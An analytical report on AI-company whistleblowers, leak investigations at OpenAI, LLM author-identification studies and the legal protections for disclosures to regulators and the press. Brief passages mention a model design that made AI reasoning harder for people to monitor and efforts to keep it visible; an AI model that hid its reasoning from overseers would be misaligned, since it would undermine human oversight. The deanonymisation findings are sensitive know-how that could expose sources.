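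| OpenAI security story, September 2026 | Unnamed | No specific request | None that officials have publicly tied to it | None |
| Axios report on unreleased models, November 2026 | Unnamed | Some sources wanted training to stop | Four senators call for action | None |

Coxon got the widest response, but the table cannot show that this was because he used his name. Few members of Congress can have missed his posts. Four senators responded to the Axios report within about a day, but their party had just won an election in which AI was an issue. Eight cases that differ in audience, timing and subject are far too few to isolate the effect of using a name.

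The table's last column shows that the only insiders' request a legislature has even partly granted was for protection for insiders. This makes some sense, because protecting employees who report risks costs little, and a legislator can support it without deciding whether AI is likely to kill anyone. A ban on improving models would cost the companies billions of dollars, and legislators would have to believe the forecast behind it.

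The main problem may be that legislators and regulators have had little time to act on the latest cases, which are only weeks or months old. But Frances Haugen's case suggests that more time may not be enough. Four months after she testified to the Senate in October 2021, Blumenthal and a Republican colleague introduced the Kids Online Safety Act, citing what she had disclosed. The Senate passed it in 2024 by 91 votes to 3, but the House did not. In July 2026 parents were still asking a Senate committee to take up a new version.

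The European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act, a major law on online platforms, in December 2020, ten months before Haugen revealed her name. European legislators passed it in 2022, a year after she addressed them. As with the Senate bill and Coxon, the proposal existed before the insider came forward. An employee who wants a new law might therefore do best to disclose something relevant to a bill legislators are already considering.

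### What officials can do with a name or a tip

Congress and the agencies need different things from an insider. A congressional committee wants to persuade colleagues and the public, and a named witness is very useful for that. Members of both parties can question the witness, and knowingly lying to them is a crime. If Saunders had spoken anonymously to a newspaper about OpenAI's access controls, senators could have quoted the story but not asked him in public how he knew.

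Committee staff can also speak to an insider confidentially and use the information to decide what to ask the company. But the committee can't present an unidentified person as a public witness, or let sceptical members test that person's account in an open hearing.

An agency often doesn't need a public witness. For example, an engineer whose company cut a safety test from four weeks to one could contact the FTC in confidence.

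1. The staff check whether the shorter test could have broken a law that the agency enforces. The FTC has no general power over AI safety, but it can act against companies that deceive consumers. If the company had advertised a four-week test, the engineer's tip might be enough to justify an investigation.
2. The agency demands the company's test schedules and marketing material, without mentioning the engineer.
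3. If the schedule shows a one-week test, investigators can question the managers who approved it.
4. The agency can then build its case on the company's own records. It may never need the engineer to testify.

Investigators use the tip to find documents, which then provide the evidence. They could use the two OpenAI employees' account this way, even though the employees gave it to a newspaper, because it revealed that a particular email exchange existed. An agency investigating OpenAI's security could request those emails without knowing who had described them to the Times.

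In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged employees from reporting wrongdoing to the authorities. The whistleblowers withheld their names from the public, but Senator Charles Grassley's office gave the newspaper a copy of the complaint.

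Confidential tips have drawbacks for an employee who wants to warn the public. The SEC normally does not say whether it is investigating, so the employee may wait years without knowing if anyone has read the complaint. An agency also has to find a law that the company might have broken, so the FTC or the SEC cannot easily investigate a claim like "This company is gambling with our lives." Congress, however, can change the law to address a danger that is still legal.

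### Whether investigators discount anonymous allegations

An anonymous tip helps only if the people who receive it take it seriously. In 2011, James Hunton and Jacob Rose tested whether experienced members of corporate audit committees do. These board committees oversee a company's accounts, and US law requires those at listed companies to accept anonymous complaints from employees.

Hunton and Rose asked participants to read an allegation of wrongdoing, judge its credibility, and decide how many resources to spend investigating it. They varied whether the whistleblower was anonymous. Participants considered anonymous allegations less credible and assigned fewer resources to them, and were also less willing to investigate when an allegation threatened their own reputations.

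The result is plausible, but in 2014 Bentley University, Hunton's former employer, concluded that he had fabricated data for two other papers, and journals later retracted more than 30 of his publications. His experiments are therefore not reliable evidence unless other researchers have found the same thing. This one has some independent support, because in 2012 Cynthia Guthrie, Carolyn Norman and Rose reported that chief audit executives, who run companies' internal audits, also considered anonymous allegations less credible.

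Neither experiment involved legislators or regulators, whose incentives differ from a company's. A director who investigates an allegation may discover that the board missed something, while a senator who investigates OpenAI has much less to lose and may win votes. Company boards might therefore discount anonymous allegations more heavily than Congress does, which would be a problem for OpenAI's internal hotline and for the anonymous route to the board that the Right to Warn signers requested.

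The experiments also concern people who are anonymous even to the investigator. An employee who gives a regulator their name in confidence avoids most of this discounting, because the investigator can check their job and question them.

Some officials will discount a warning whoever makes it. Coxon had given his name, his employment history and his reasons. When Solender asked members of Congress about him in September, the senior Democrat on one committee, who would speak only on condition of anonymity, said, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

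## What sources risk in each case

An employee who resigns publicly immediately loses their salary and often some equity, but can estimate the loss beforehand. One who talks to a reporter in confidence loses nothing right away and may never do so, though the company could still identify them months or years later.

| What the source could lose | Resigns publicly | Stays and talks on background |
|---|---|---|
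| **Money** | Salary and unvested equity, almost certainly and at once | The same, but only if the company identifies and dismisses them |
| **Work** | This job for certain, and perhaps later ones | This job at any time, with leaking as the stated reason |
| **Reputation** | Critics examine their record within days | Nothing while the name stays secret |
| **Personal safety** | Some risk of harassment, which probably grows with the audience | Little risk from the public while the name stays secret |
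| **Influence at the company** | Ends with the job | Continues unless managers become suspicious |

### Kokotajlo's equity

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in April 2024. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most work. He refused to sign the exit agreement, which would have barred him from criticising OpenAI.

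Time's *Daniel Kokotajlo* says the OpenAI equity at stake was worth about $2 million. Kokotajlo wrote in an online discussion that it was hard to value but was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. If both estimates are right, the rest of the family's net worth was at most about $350,000.

He was not sure the sacrifice had been worth it. By refusing to sign, he had risked $2 million for the right to criticise OpenAI, but he still could not publish its secrets because of a duty of confidentiality from when he joined. One person in the discussion asked whether he could have done more good by signing and giving the money away. Another considered raising money to compensate him for part of it, which might have encouraged later employees to refuse too.

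Kokotajlo probably kept his shares, but when he refused to sign, he couldn't have known that he would. About five weeks after he left, OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity, whether or not they had signed.

Coxon gave up shares he had not yet earned, whereas Kokotajlo risked shares he had already earned. Coxon told Mills that Anthropic employees must stay for six months before any shares vest, and he left after four. Mills contrasts him with researchers, particularly at Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and had presumably collected their stock. An employee who plans to resign in protest can therefore lose much less money by waiting for the next vesting date, though the warning comes later and their information may be out of date.

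### Work and harassment after speaking openly

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Gebru said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. Anonymous online accounts then harassed Gebru and her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, who had defended her. Google dismissed Mitchell two months later and said she had moved confidential files out of the company.

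People who criticise their employer under their own names without resigning can lose their jobs, even for mild criticism. In February 2025, Benjamin De Kraker, who worked at Elon Musk's company xAI, posted a personal ranking of coding models that put xAI's forthcoming Grok 3 below some of OpenAI's. He said xAI told him to delete the post or be fired, so he resigned. Evan Hubinger said something far more damaging about Anthropic in 2026 and was still working there afterwards, so the risk depends heavily on the company and how much it needs the person.

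Reporters do not appear to have described threats against Coxon. His critics mostly attacked his motives and his short time at Anthropic. But with well over 100 million views, even a tiny share of hostile readers would be a lot of people.

Several well-known critics of OpenAI and Google have done well since leaving. Jan Leike was leading safety research at Anthropic within two weeks of leaving OpenAI. Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose 2025 scenario *AI 2027* became one of the most widely read predictions about AI. Gebru founded a research institute, and Mitchell joined Hugging Face.

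These careers are a poor guide for most employees. All four people had rare skills or were already prominent, and companies and donors were spending heavily on AI at the time. A contractor who complains publicly and then cannot find work is unlikely to make the news. Some damage would also be hard to see, since companies rarely say why they chose not to interview someone.

### Leak investigations and dismissals

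OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Woo and Palazzolo learned of the dismissals from one unnamed person, so their report, *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, also relied on a leak. The reporters could not establish what the two researchers had supposedly leaked.

Aschenbrenner worked on safety and had sided with Ilya Sutskever, who took part in the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman. Aschenbrenner later said that he had written a memo criticising OpenAI's security, and that the company reprimanded him for sharing it with the board after a serious security incident. He said that the leak OpenAI cited when it dismissed him was a harmless brainstorming document he had sent to three outside researchers. OpenAI told The New York Times that his security concerns had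 not led to his dismissal.

Outsiders cannot settle this dispute without seeing the document. Even by OpenAI's account, though, it went to researchers, not to a newspaper. Aschenbrenner recovered quickly, founding an investment fund that managed more than $1.5 billion by the following year.

OpenAI has since used its own technology to look for leakers, according to a February 2026 report in The Information, relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*. When a news story about the company appears, its security team reportedly gives the text to a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents and staff messages. The tool then suggests possible sources based on who had access to the information. The report relied on one unnamed person, and it is unclear whether the tool has ever caught anyone.

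Other companies investigate leaks too. In February 2025 Meta said it had dismissed about 20 employees for sharing confidential information outside the company and that it expected to dismiss more.

The largest dispute at OpenAI began with an article in The Information on 1 September 2026 about Astra, one of its new models. The article described a design that improved the model's performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected a leak. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, summarising The Wall Street Journal, says security staff called in Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni and wanted them to unlock their own phones and then show their messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of model designs to an outside safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, including in disappearing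 messages.

OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October. A spokesperson said they had broken its policies on sensitive information and "the trust essential to our work", CBS News reported in *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. Each then described the reasons differently.

- **Korbak** was the technical contact for METR, the research organisation that OpenAI had asked to audit its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He told readers on X that OpenAI had dismissed him, verbally, for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.
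- **Wang** said that OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked its IT staff to remove it when she no longer needed it, but they had not done so. She said she had opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.
- **Balesni** had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI reasoning visible. He believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

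In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being The Information's source and said they did not know who was. They argued that they had no motive, since the article had undermined their work on limiting such designs. OpenAI replied that it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It also said it never dismisses anyone for raising concerns, according to KSL's *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy*.

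Both sides could be partly right. The three may have had nothing to do with the article but still have broken a rule, and investigators may have discovered the violation while looking for the article's source. OpenAI had good reason to worry about security, since the dismissals followed the arrest of one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. But it has published no specific evidence against the researchers. They say the policies for the Hugging Face investigation were still developing as they worked, so any rule they broke may not have been clear at the time.

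None of the five dismissed OpenAI researchers is publicly known to have been an unnamed source for a news story. Their cases show that OpenAI takes leaks seriously, but not how likely the company is to catch an employee who talks to a reporter. If a company dismisses one employee for talking, the risk is 1% if 100 employees talked and 33% if only three did. The public can't tell which is closer to the truth, because sources who aren't caught stay unknown.

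Companies may also suspect a source without acting. In October 1972 President Nixon's chief of staff told him that Mark Felt, a senior FBI official, was leaking information about the Watergate scandal. They left Felt in place, partly because he knew so much. Felt first confirmed publicly in 2005 that he had been The Washington Post's source. An unnamed source may therefore go decades without knowing who suspects them.

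### How a convincing detail narrows the search

The candidate pool is everyone who could have supplied a given piece of information. For example, a newspaper could write three different versions of a story reporting that an AI company cut a safety test from four weeks to one.

| What the story says | People who knew | Chance that any one of them was the source | Innocent people in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
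| The company shortened the test | 400 | 0.25% | 399 |
| A manager told a meeting there was no time for the full test | 12 | 8% | 11 |
| The final schedule had a handwritten note cancelling week two | 3 | 33% | 2 |

The percentages assume that there was one source, that the source was in the pool, and that the company has no other evidence.

The third version is the most convincing, because someone inventing the story would be unlikely to think of the note, but it is also by far the most dangerous for the source. A reporter can use the note to check the account and then leave it out, which protects the source but gives readers less reason to believe the story. Finding a second person who saw the note would not help much if only three people saw it. A document that 400 people had received would be far better, since readers could see the evidence and there would still be many possible sources.

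Real stories vary in the same way. About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to warn the police about the future Tumbler Ridge suspect, so an account of that debate could have had as few possible sources as the account of the meeting, though some of the dozen may have told colleagues. The email exchange about OpenAI's security probably had even fewer possible sources. Sources for the Axios report on unreleased models were better protected. The report cited more than two dozen people and described a general mood at two large companies, and a company would find it hard to fire everyone who shared that mood.

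The main advantage of staying in the job is that an employee can keep talking to a reporter, but each disclosure makes the employee easier to identify. Suppose a company has 4,000 employees and a source gives a reporter three facts over two years, each known to 400 people. If knowing one fact doesn't make a person more likely to know another, only about 40 people know the first two and about four know all three. In practice, the same senior people tend to know many things, so the pool would shrink more slowly.

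Managers suspect some people in a pool of possible sources more than others. If one of the 12 people at a meeting often criticises the company, and managers think the critic is five times as likely to talk as each of the others, the critic's share of the suspicion rises from 8% to 31%. Someone who has raised concerns internally may therefore be at greater risk than a quiet colleague, even if both tell the reporter the same thing.

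### Language models that recognise an author

A source's own words can also identify them. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, December 2026) reports how often language models could name an author from a text alone, without web access, a list of suspects or writing samples. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 performed best.

| Texts | Model | Authors named correctly |
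|---|---|---|
| 15,136 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine learning conference | Fable 5.2 | 55% |
| Recent Reddit comments, all users studied | Fable 5.2 | 31% |
| Recent Reddit comments, users with over 500 posts in the past year | Fable 5.2 | 69% |
| 91 recent stories by unknown authors | Opus 5.5 | 0% |

The conference reviews had never been public, so the model could not have memorised who wrote them. Its success depended mostly on how much of a person's other writing it had probably seen in training. Opus 5.5 identified who wrote 92% of stories by people it described as very familiar, but fewer than 2% of texts by people it described as completely unfamiliar. A well-known safety researcher with years of papers and posts is therefore much more exposed than a junior engineer who has published nothing.

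Fable 5.2's confidence was also a fairly good guide to whether it was right. Across the public texts, it reported at least 25% confidence in a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were correct. Having an AI model rewrite a text only partly protected its author, because the ideas and subject matter still offered clues.

An employer trying to find out who wrote a leaked memo would have far fewer people to consider than these models did. A short list makes identification easier, but not certain. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), models correctly picked a scientific paper's author from a few candidates 42% of the time, compared with 11% for human researchers.

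The subjects people write about can identify them even when their style does not. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that could search the web. They gave the agents summaries of posts by 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, with names and links removed. The agents correctly identified 226 of the users (67%), named the wrong person for 25 and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These users had not been trying to hide, so the agents would probably identify a smaller share of people who were.

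None of these studies tested text as short as a typical newspaper quotation from an unnamed source, but length seems to matter. Desai and colleagues also tested private reviews contributed by four of the study's authors and two PhD students. Fable 5.2 named the writer of 68% of the full reviews but only 31% of the much shorter summaries that senior reviewers write, although those summaries came from just two people. An employee quoted briefly without a name in a news story is therefore much safer from this technique than one who posts a long unsigned essay. Readers could probably learn more about the employee's identity from the facts in a short quotation than from its style.

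### Colleagues who come under suspicion

An unnamed source also puts other people at risk, usually without their consent. If only three people could have told the story, two innocent colleagues come under suspicion along with the source. If the company has no other evidence and dismisses one of the three, it has a two-in-three chance of dismissing the wrong person.

AI tools could make such mistakes more common by making accusations seem scientific. A manager who relied on a model that was right 42% of the time would accuse the wrong person more often than the right one. Even Fable 5.2's more confident answers in the experiment were wrong 13% of the time. That error rate might be acceptable for a historian attributing an old letter, but it is too high for a company deciding whom to dismiss.

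If Korbak, Wang and Balesni are telling the truth about the Astra article, they came under suspicion because of somebody else's leak. Their employer was looking for the source, and might have found nothing to hold against them if the article had never appeared. They also wrote that there were rumours about a "shared board-level memo", and that OpenAI had never asked them about it, so they had no chance to respond.

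The suspicion can also affect people whom nobody has accused. Korbak and colleagues said their former coworkers had become afraid to speak and no longer knew where the limits were. Korbak and colleagues have an interest in saying so, but the effect is plausible. An employee who sees three people lose their jobs after talking to outside experts may well stop having such conversations, even when they are part of the job.

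A named source spares colleagues most of this. After Coxon's resignation, Anthropic did not need to find out who had posted the warning. But a named source can still expose other people by describing what they said, and Anthropic might have wondered who had told Coxon about executives' private fears. He limited that risk by not identifying the executives.

### Losing access and influence

When people resign over safety, fewer people who share their concerns remain at the company. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports an August 2024 estimate by Kokotajlo, a former employee, that nearly half the OpenAI staff who had once focused on the long-term risks of advanced AI had left within several months. They had not all left in protest, but each departure removed someone who could have objected in a meeting or refused to approve a test.

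Sources with a specific responsibility lose the most. After OpenAI dismissed them, Korbak and Balesni could criticise the company much more freely, but Korbak could no longer help METR with its audit, and Balesni could no longer press from inside for AI reasoning to stay visible. In their letter, they and Wang said they feared that OpenAI would use the firings to justify giving outside auditors less access.

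Coxon probably gave up less influence of this kind, since he was new to Anthropic and did not work on safety. Hubinger would give up far more by resigning, because he leads the research that Anthropic would need to have a plan for superintelligence. A senior safety researcher may therefore do more good by staying, as long as managers still listen. An unnamed source can stay too, but a company that suspects them can stop inviting them to meetings long before it has enough evidence to fire them.

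## What the law protects when an employee talks to a reporter

In the United States, an employee who tells a government agency about a danger at an AI company has some legal protection, but usually has none for telling a newspaper the same thing. Whistleblower laws for private companies typically list who may receive a report, and journalists are not included.

Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann, two auditors at Boeing, spent months complaining to managers about how the company audited its computer controls. When a reporter from the Seattle Post-Intelligencer first contacted them, neither replied, because they hoped to resolve the matter internally. Neumann later gave her an interview, and Tides sent her internal documents. Boeing monitored their work computers and email, discovered the contact and dismissed them both in 2007.

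The auditors sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud to federal agencies, Congress or a supervisor. They argued that a newspaper story could bring the information to Congress or a regulator. Writing for a federal appeals court in *Nicholas Tides, et al v. The Boeing Company*, Judge Silverman (2011) rejected this argument because it would cover disclosures to almost anyone, and wrote that "leaks to the media are not protected."

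Federal employees have more protection. Silverman pointed out that a separate law, the Whistleblower Protection Act, covers "any disclosure" they make of certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger, unless the information is secret by law. Courts have applied it to employees who went to the press. A government scientist who tests AI models may therefore be freer to warn a reporter about them than the engineer who built them.

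Sarbanes-Oxley should now cover Anthropic's staff, because the company has sold shares to the public. It would protect an employee who told Congress that Anthropic had misled investors about its safety tests, but not one who told The New York Times.

### California's two laws

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees who report a suspected violation of the law to a government agency, a manager, a colleague with authority to investigate, or a public body holding an inquiry (Justia, *CA Labor Code § 1102.5*, 2024). An employer also may not punish someone it suspects of having made such a report. But the section does not stop a company from acting against an employee who reveals trade secrets.

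Many of the dangers that AI employees worry about break no law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) say in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that this is why ordinary whistleblower laws did not help the signers of the Right to Warn letter.

SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, partly fills the gap. According to AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents can report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken a law. They can report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with similar responsibilities who has authority to investigate.

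The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It covers only harm from a single incident and sets the same thresholds as Anthropic's draft bill: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The list of causes is similar, but adds chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, identifies several gaps. The law does not protect contractors, although companies often hire them to test models. It is also unclear about whether it covers only a safety team or a large part of the company. "Federal authority" may not include members of Congress. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible for protection.

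The public will also learn little from what employees report under SB 53. Their reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the attorney general will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them, starting in January 2027. SB 53's protection for employees may not last, since the draft Senate bill that Stan described would override state AI laws. Section 1102.5 would probably survive because it applies to every industry.

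### A federal bill for AI insiders

Senator Charles Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who tell regulators, managers or any member of Congress about a violation of federal law, a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI. William Saunders's testimony about OpenAI's access controls would have counted as a report of such a security lapse.

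An employee who won a case under the bill would get the job back and twice the lost pay, and companies could not use contracts to make staff give up these rights. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want changes. The bill does not mention equity, which makes up about half of an engineer's pay at Anthropic by the estimates they cite, and it leaves out researchers at independent organisations that test a company's models. They also fear that a company could defeat a claim by pointing to any response to a danger, even a cosmetic one.

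Like Sarbanes-Oxley, the bill does not mention reporters, so a court would probably read its list of recipients as Silverman read the earlier one.

The bill has not become law. PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), lists it with the Senate committee responsible for labour, and it appears to have still been there in early December 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the new members take their seats in January, it will expire and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

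### The complaint about OpenAI's agreements

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with the agency's staff about a possible securities violation. The official text, eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, also forbids threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement to impede such communication.

The whistleblowers who complained to the SEC in 2024 alleged that OpenAI's agreements broke this rule. Their lawyers' announcement, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), lists four problems:

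1. The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for telling the SEC about securities violations.
2. Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
3. Employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential, even though the agreements contained violations.
4. Employees had to give up the rewards that federal law offers to whistleblowers.

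They asked the SEC to inspect all of OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements, fine the company for each improper one, and make it tell past and present staff about their rights. On 1 August, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman asking for copies of any revised agreements. He also asked how many employees had sought OpenAI's permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities.

Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024) reports that the SEC would not tell reporters whether it had received a complaint. No outcome has become public. A fine might not have hurt OpenAI much. The agency fined J.P. Morgan $18 million under the same rule in January 2024, but in May 2026 it fined the retailer Foot Locker only $148,000. That was about $1,000 for each former employee who had signed an improper agreement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement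 Developments for May 2026* (2026).

Rule 21F-17 protects employees who talk to the SEC, but not those who talk to The Washington Post. The complaint still reached the press through Grassley's office, to which the whistleblowers had given their letter, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. This may be one of the safer ways for an employee to get a document into the news, because the employee deals only with officials. But the officials decide whether and when to release it, and the employee needs a plausible violation of securities law to report.

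Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI whistleblowers file complaint with SEC on illegal NDAs* notes that the lawyers also cited the Defend Trade Secrets Act. That law gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation, but not for disclosing it to a reporter.

### When employees may complain to the press

Labour law is the main exception. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together to improve their working conditions, including by appealing to the public for support. The NLRB, the board that enforces the act, has highlighted the case of poultry workers whose employer fired them after they discussed their grievances with a newspaper reporter. The Brechner Center (2019) found that, more than a dozen times in three decades, the board had ordered employers to withdraw bans on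 talking to the media.

The act excludes supervisors, so Hubinger, as a team leader, probably could not rely on it. Other employees can lose its protection through what they say. In 2016 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in favour of technicians who installed DirecTV equipment and had criticised a pay policy on television news. The court weighed employees' right to appeal to the public against the employer's right to dismiss disloyal staff. According to the law firm Bradley's *Bring in the TV Cameras*, the court's test protects such remarks unless they are "flagrantly disloyal" or "maliciously untrue".

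A year later, another appeals court ruled against workers at a sandwich chain who wanted paid sick leave and had put up posters suggesting that the sandwiches could make customers ill. The court considered the posters too disloyal to protect, according to Justia's summary of the case. An AI employee who tells a reporter that a model is dangerous looks more like the sandwich workers than the technicians. Testers who complained together that managers had made them work through the night before a launch would have a better claim.

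Section 7 can also limit what a company puts in its exit agreements. In 2023 the board ruled against severance agreements that broadly forbade employees to disparage the employer or reveal the terms, according to Open Casebook's *Protected Concerted Activity*. OpenAI's exit agreement forbade both. The ruling reversed two decisions from Trump's first term, and a later board could change the rule back.

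### Public disclosure in the European Union

European law does protect some employees who go to the press. Under Article 15 of Directive 2019/1937, the EU's whistleblower directive, a person may make information public in any of these situations:

- They have reported to an authority, with or without trying the company first, and nobody has taken appropriate action in time. An authority normally has three months to respond, or six in justified cases.
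- They have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage.
- They have reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or achieve little, for example because somebody might destroy the evidence.

Employees must also have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true. Article 6 also protects people who disclose anonymously and whose employers later identify them. An unnamed source in Paris who met these conditions could therefore challenge a dismissal that one in San Francisco would probably have to accept.

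The directive covers only breaches of EU law in certain areas. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act adds breaches of that act from 2 August 2026. The act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Skipping a required evaluation could therefore be a breach, but ignoring a purely internal rule normally would not.

Member states put the directive into effect through their own laws, so it mainly helps people who work in the EU. An OpenAI engineer in San Francisco could report a breach to the EU's AI Office, but would struggle to use the directive in a dispute with an American employer.

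### What a reporter's promise is worth in court

An American source whom whistleblower law does not protect has to rely on the reporter to keep their name secret. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the First Amendment does not let reporters refuse to testify before a grand jury. Paul Branzburg, a Kentucky reporter, had watched two people make hashish and promised not to identify them. Justice Lewis Powell, whose vote decided the case, wrote separately that judges should weigh press freedom against the need for testimony in each case. Many lower courts have since given reporters partial protection, especially in civil lawsuits.

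A reporter can still be jailed for keeping a promise not to name a source. Judith Miller of The New York Times spent 85 days in jail for this in 2005.

Nearly every state protects reporters to some extent, usually through a statute known as a shield law. California's constitution prevents courts from holding reporters in contempt for refusing to identify a source. In 2004 Apple sued unknown people who had leaked plans for an unreleased product, and tried to obtain the email records of a website that had published them. A California appeals court blocked the attempt in 2006. An AI company trying to identify a leaker through the state's courts would face the same obstacle.

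State shield laws do not bind federal prosecutors, and there appears to be no federal shield law. The House passed a federal shield bill, the PRESS Act, in January 2024, but the Senate did not. In 2025 the Justice Department withdrew a policy that had largely stopped prosecutors from seeking reporters' records in leak investigations. Stealing trade secrets can be a federal crime, so a leak from an AI company could in principle come before a federal grand jury. It would be unusual, though, to prosecute someone for warning a newspaper about safety.

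A source can sue a newspaper that breaks a promise not to name them. In 1982 Dan Cohen, who was working on a political campaign in Minnesota, gave reporters damaging court records about an opposing candidate on condition of anonymity. Editors at two newspapers overruled their reporters and printed Cohen's name, and his employer fired him the same day. The Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that the First Amendment did not prevent him from suing, and he eventually won $200,000.

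But an employer can often find the source without the reporter's help, as Boeing did.

### A skipped safety test

Suppose an engineer in California learns that her employer, a large AI developer, skipped a safety test required by company policy. Whether skipping the test also broke the law depends mainly on where the company wrote that policy down.

SB 53 requires companies that develop the most powerful models and have revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. If the framework promised the test, skipping it is a violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million. If the company published a report claiming it had run the test, that could be an unlawful false statement. But if only an internal handbook required the test, the company may not have broken any law.

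| Whom she tells | The published framework promised the test | Only an internal policy required it |
|---|---|---|
| **Her manager** | Protected | Protected only if her job is covered and she reasonably believes there is a catastrophic danger |
| **The state attorney general** | Protected | The same |
| **A member of Congress** | Unclear, but her case is stronger if she is giving evidence to an inquiry | Probably unprotected, unless Congress counts as a "federal authority" |
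| **A newspaper** | Unprotected | Unprotected |

The conditions in the right-hand column are hard to meet. A missing test is not itself a danger, since the model might have passed it. The engineer would need some other reason for alarm, such as an earlier version's failure on the same test.

SB 53 makes large developers provide an anonymous internal channel for covered employees and update them monthly on what the company has done. LawAI warns that companies can probably work out who used the channel, and that the law does not forbid them to try. An employee can also contact the attorney general without giving her name, though investigators could then find it harder to ask her questions. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not require the office to keep her name confidential, even if she gives it in confidence. If she contacted Congress anonymously, it could use her information but could not call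 her as a public witness.

Staying unnamed is the main protection for an employee who talks to a newspaper, because giving her name would bring no legal benefit and would make it easy for the company to dismiss her.

Anonymity can make a retaliation case harder to win. If an employee reports to the attorney general anonymously and the company later dismisses her, she has to show that it knew or suspected she had made the report. A report under her own name would give her much better evidence.

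Using both routes could also weaken her position. Suppose she tells the attorney general on Monday and a newspaper on Friday, and the company fires her the following week. Once she shows that her official report contributed to the firing, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired her even without that report. It might be able to do so by showing that it would have fired her for talking to the newspaper.

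An employee who resigns before speaking to a reporter has no job to protect, but the company can still sue her for revealing trade secrets or breaking a confidentiality agreement. Coxon probably ran little risk of a lawsuit because he published opinions and general impressions rather than documents. An engineer who wanted to prove that her company had skipped a test would have to disclose much more.

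### Whether the law should protect leaks to the press

The best argument for protecting disclosure to the press is that officials may have no power to act. LawAI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has not broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. In Sarbanes-Oxley, Congress wanted employees to report fraud to people who could act on it, but for many AI risks there may be no such person.

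Gitau and colleagues propose conditions similar to the EU's. An employee could go public if official channels had failed or would be futile, or if there were an imminent and serious danger. They argue that this would burden companies less than detailed regulation. They also call direct disclosure to the public unprecedented for American employees, overlooking the protection federal employees already have.

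The main argument against protecting employees who disclose secrets to reporters is that nobody can take back a published secret. A company might lose years of research to a competitor because an employee misjudged a risk. Some information could also help attackers. A story explaining how engineers could bypass OpenAI's access controls would have shown thieves where to start. Companies might respond by showing test results to fewer people, so fewer employees could notice a problem.

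Gitau and colleagues would exclude classified information, but unclassified information can also be extremely dangerous, such as a weakness in a company's security or a model's instructions for making a pathogen.

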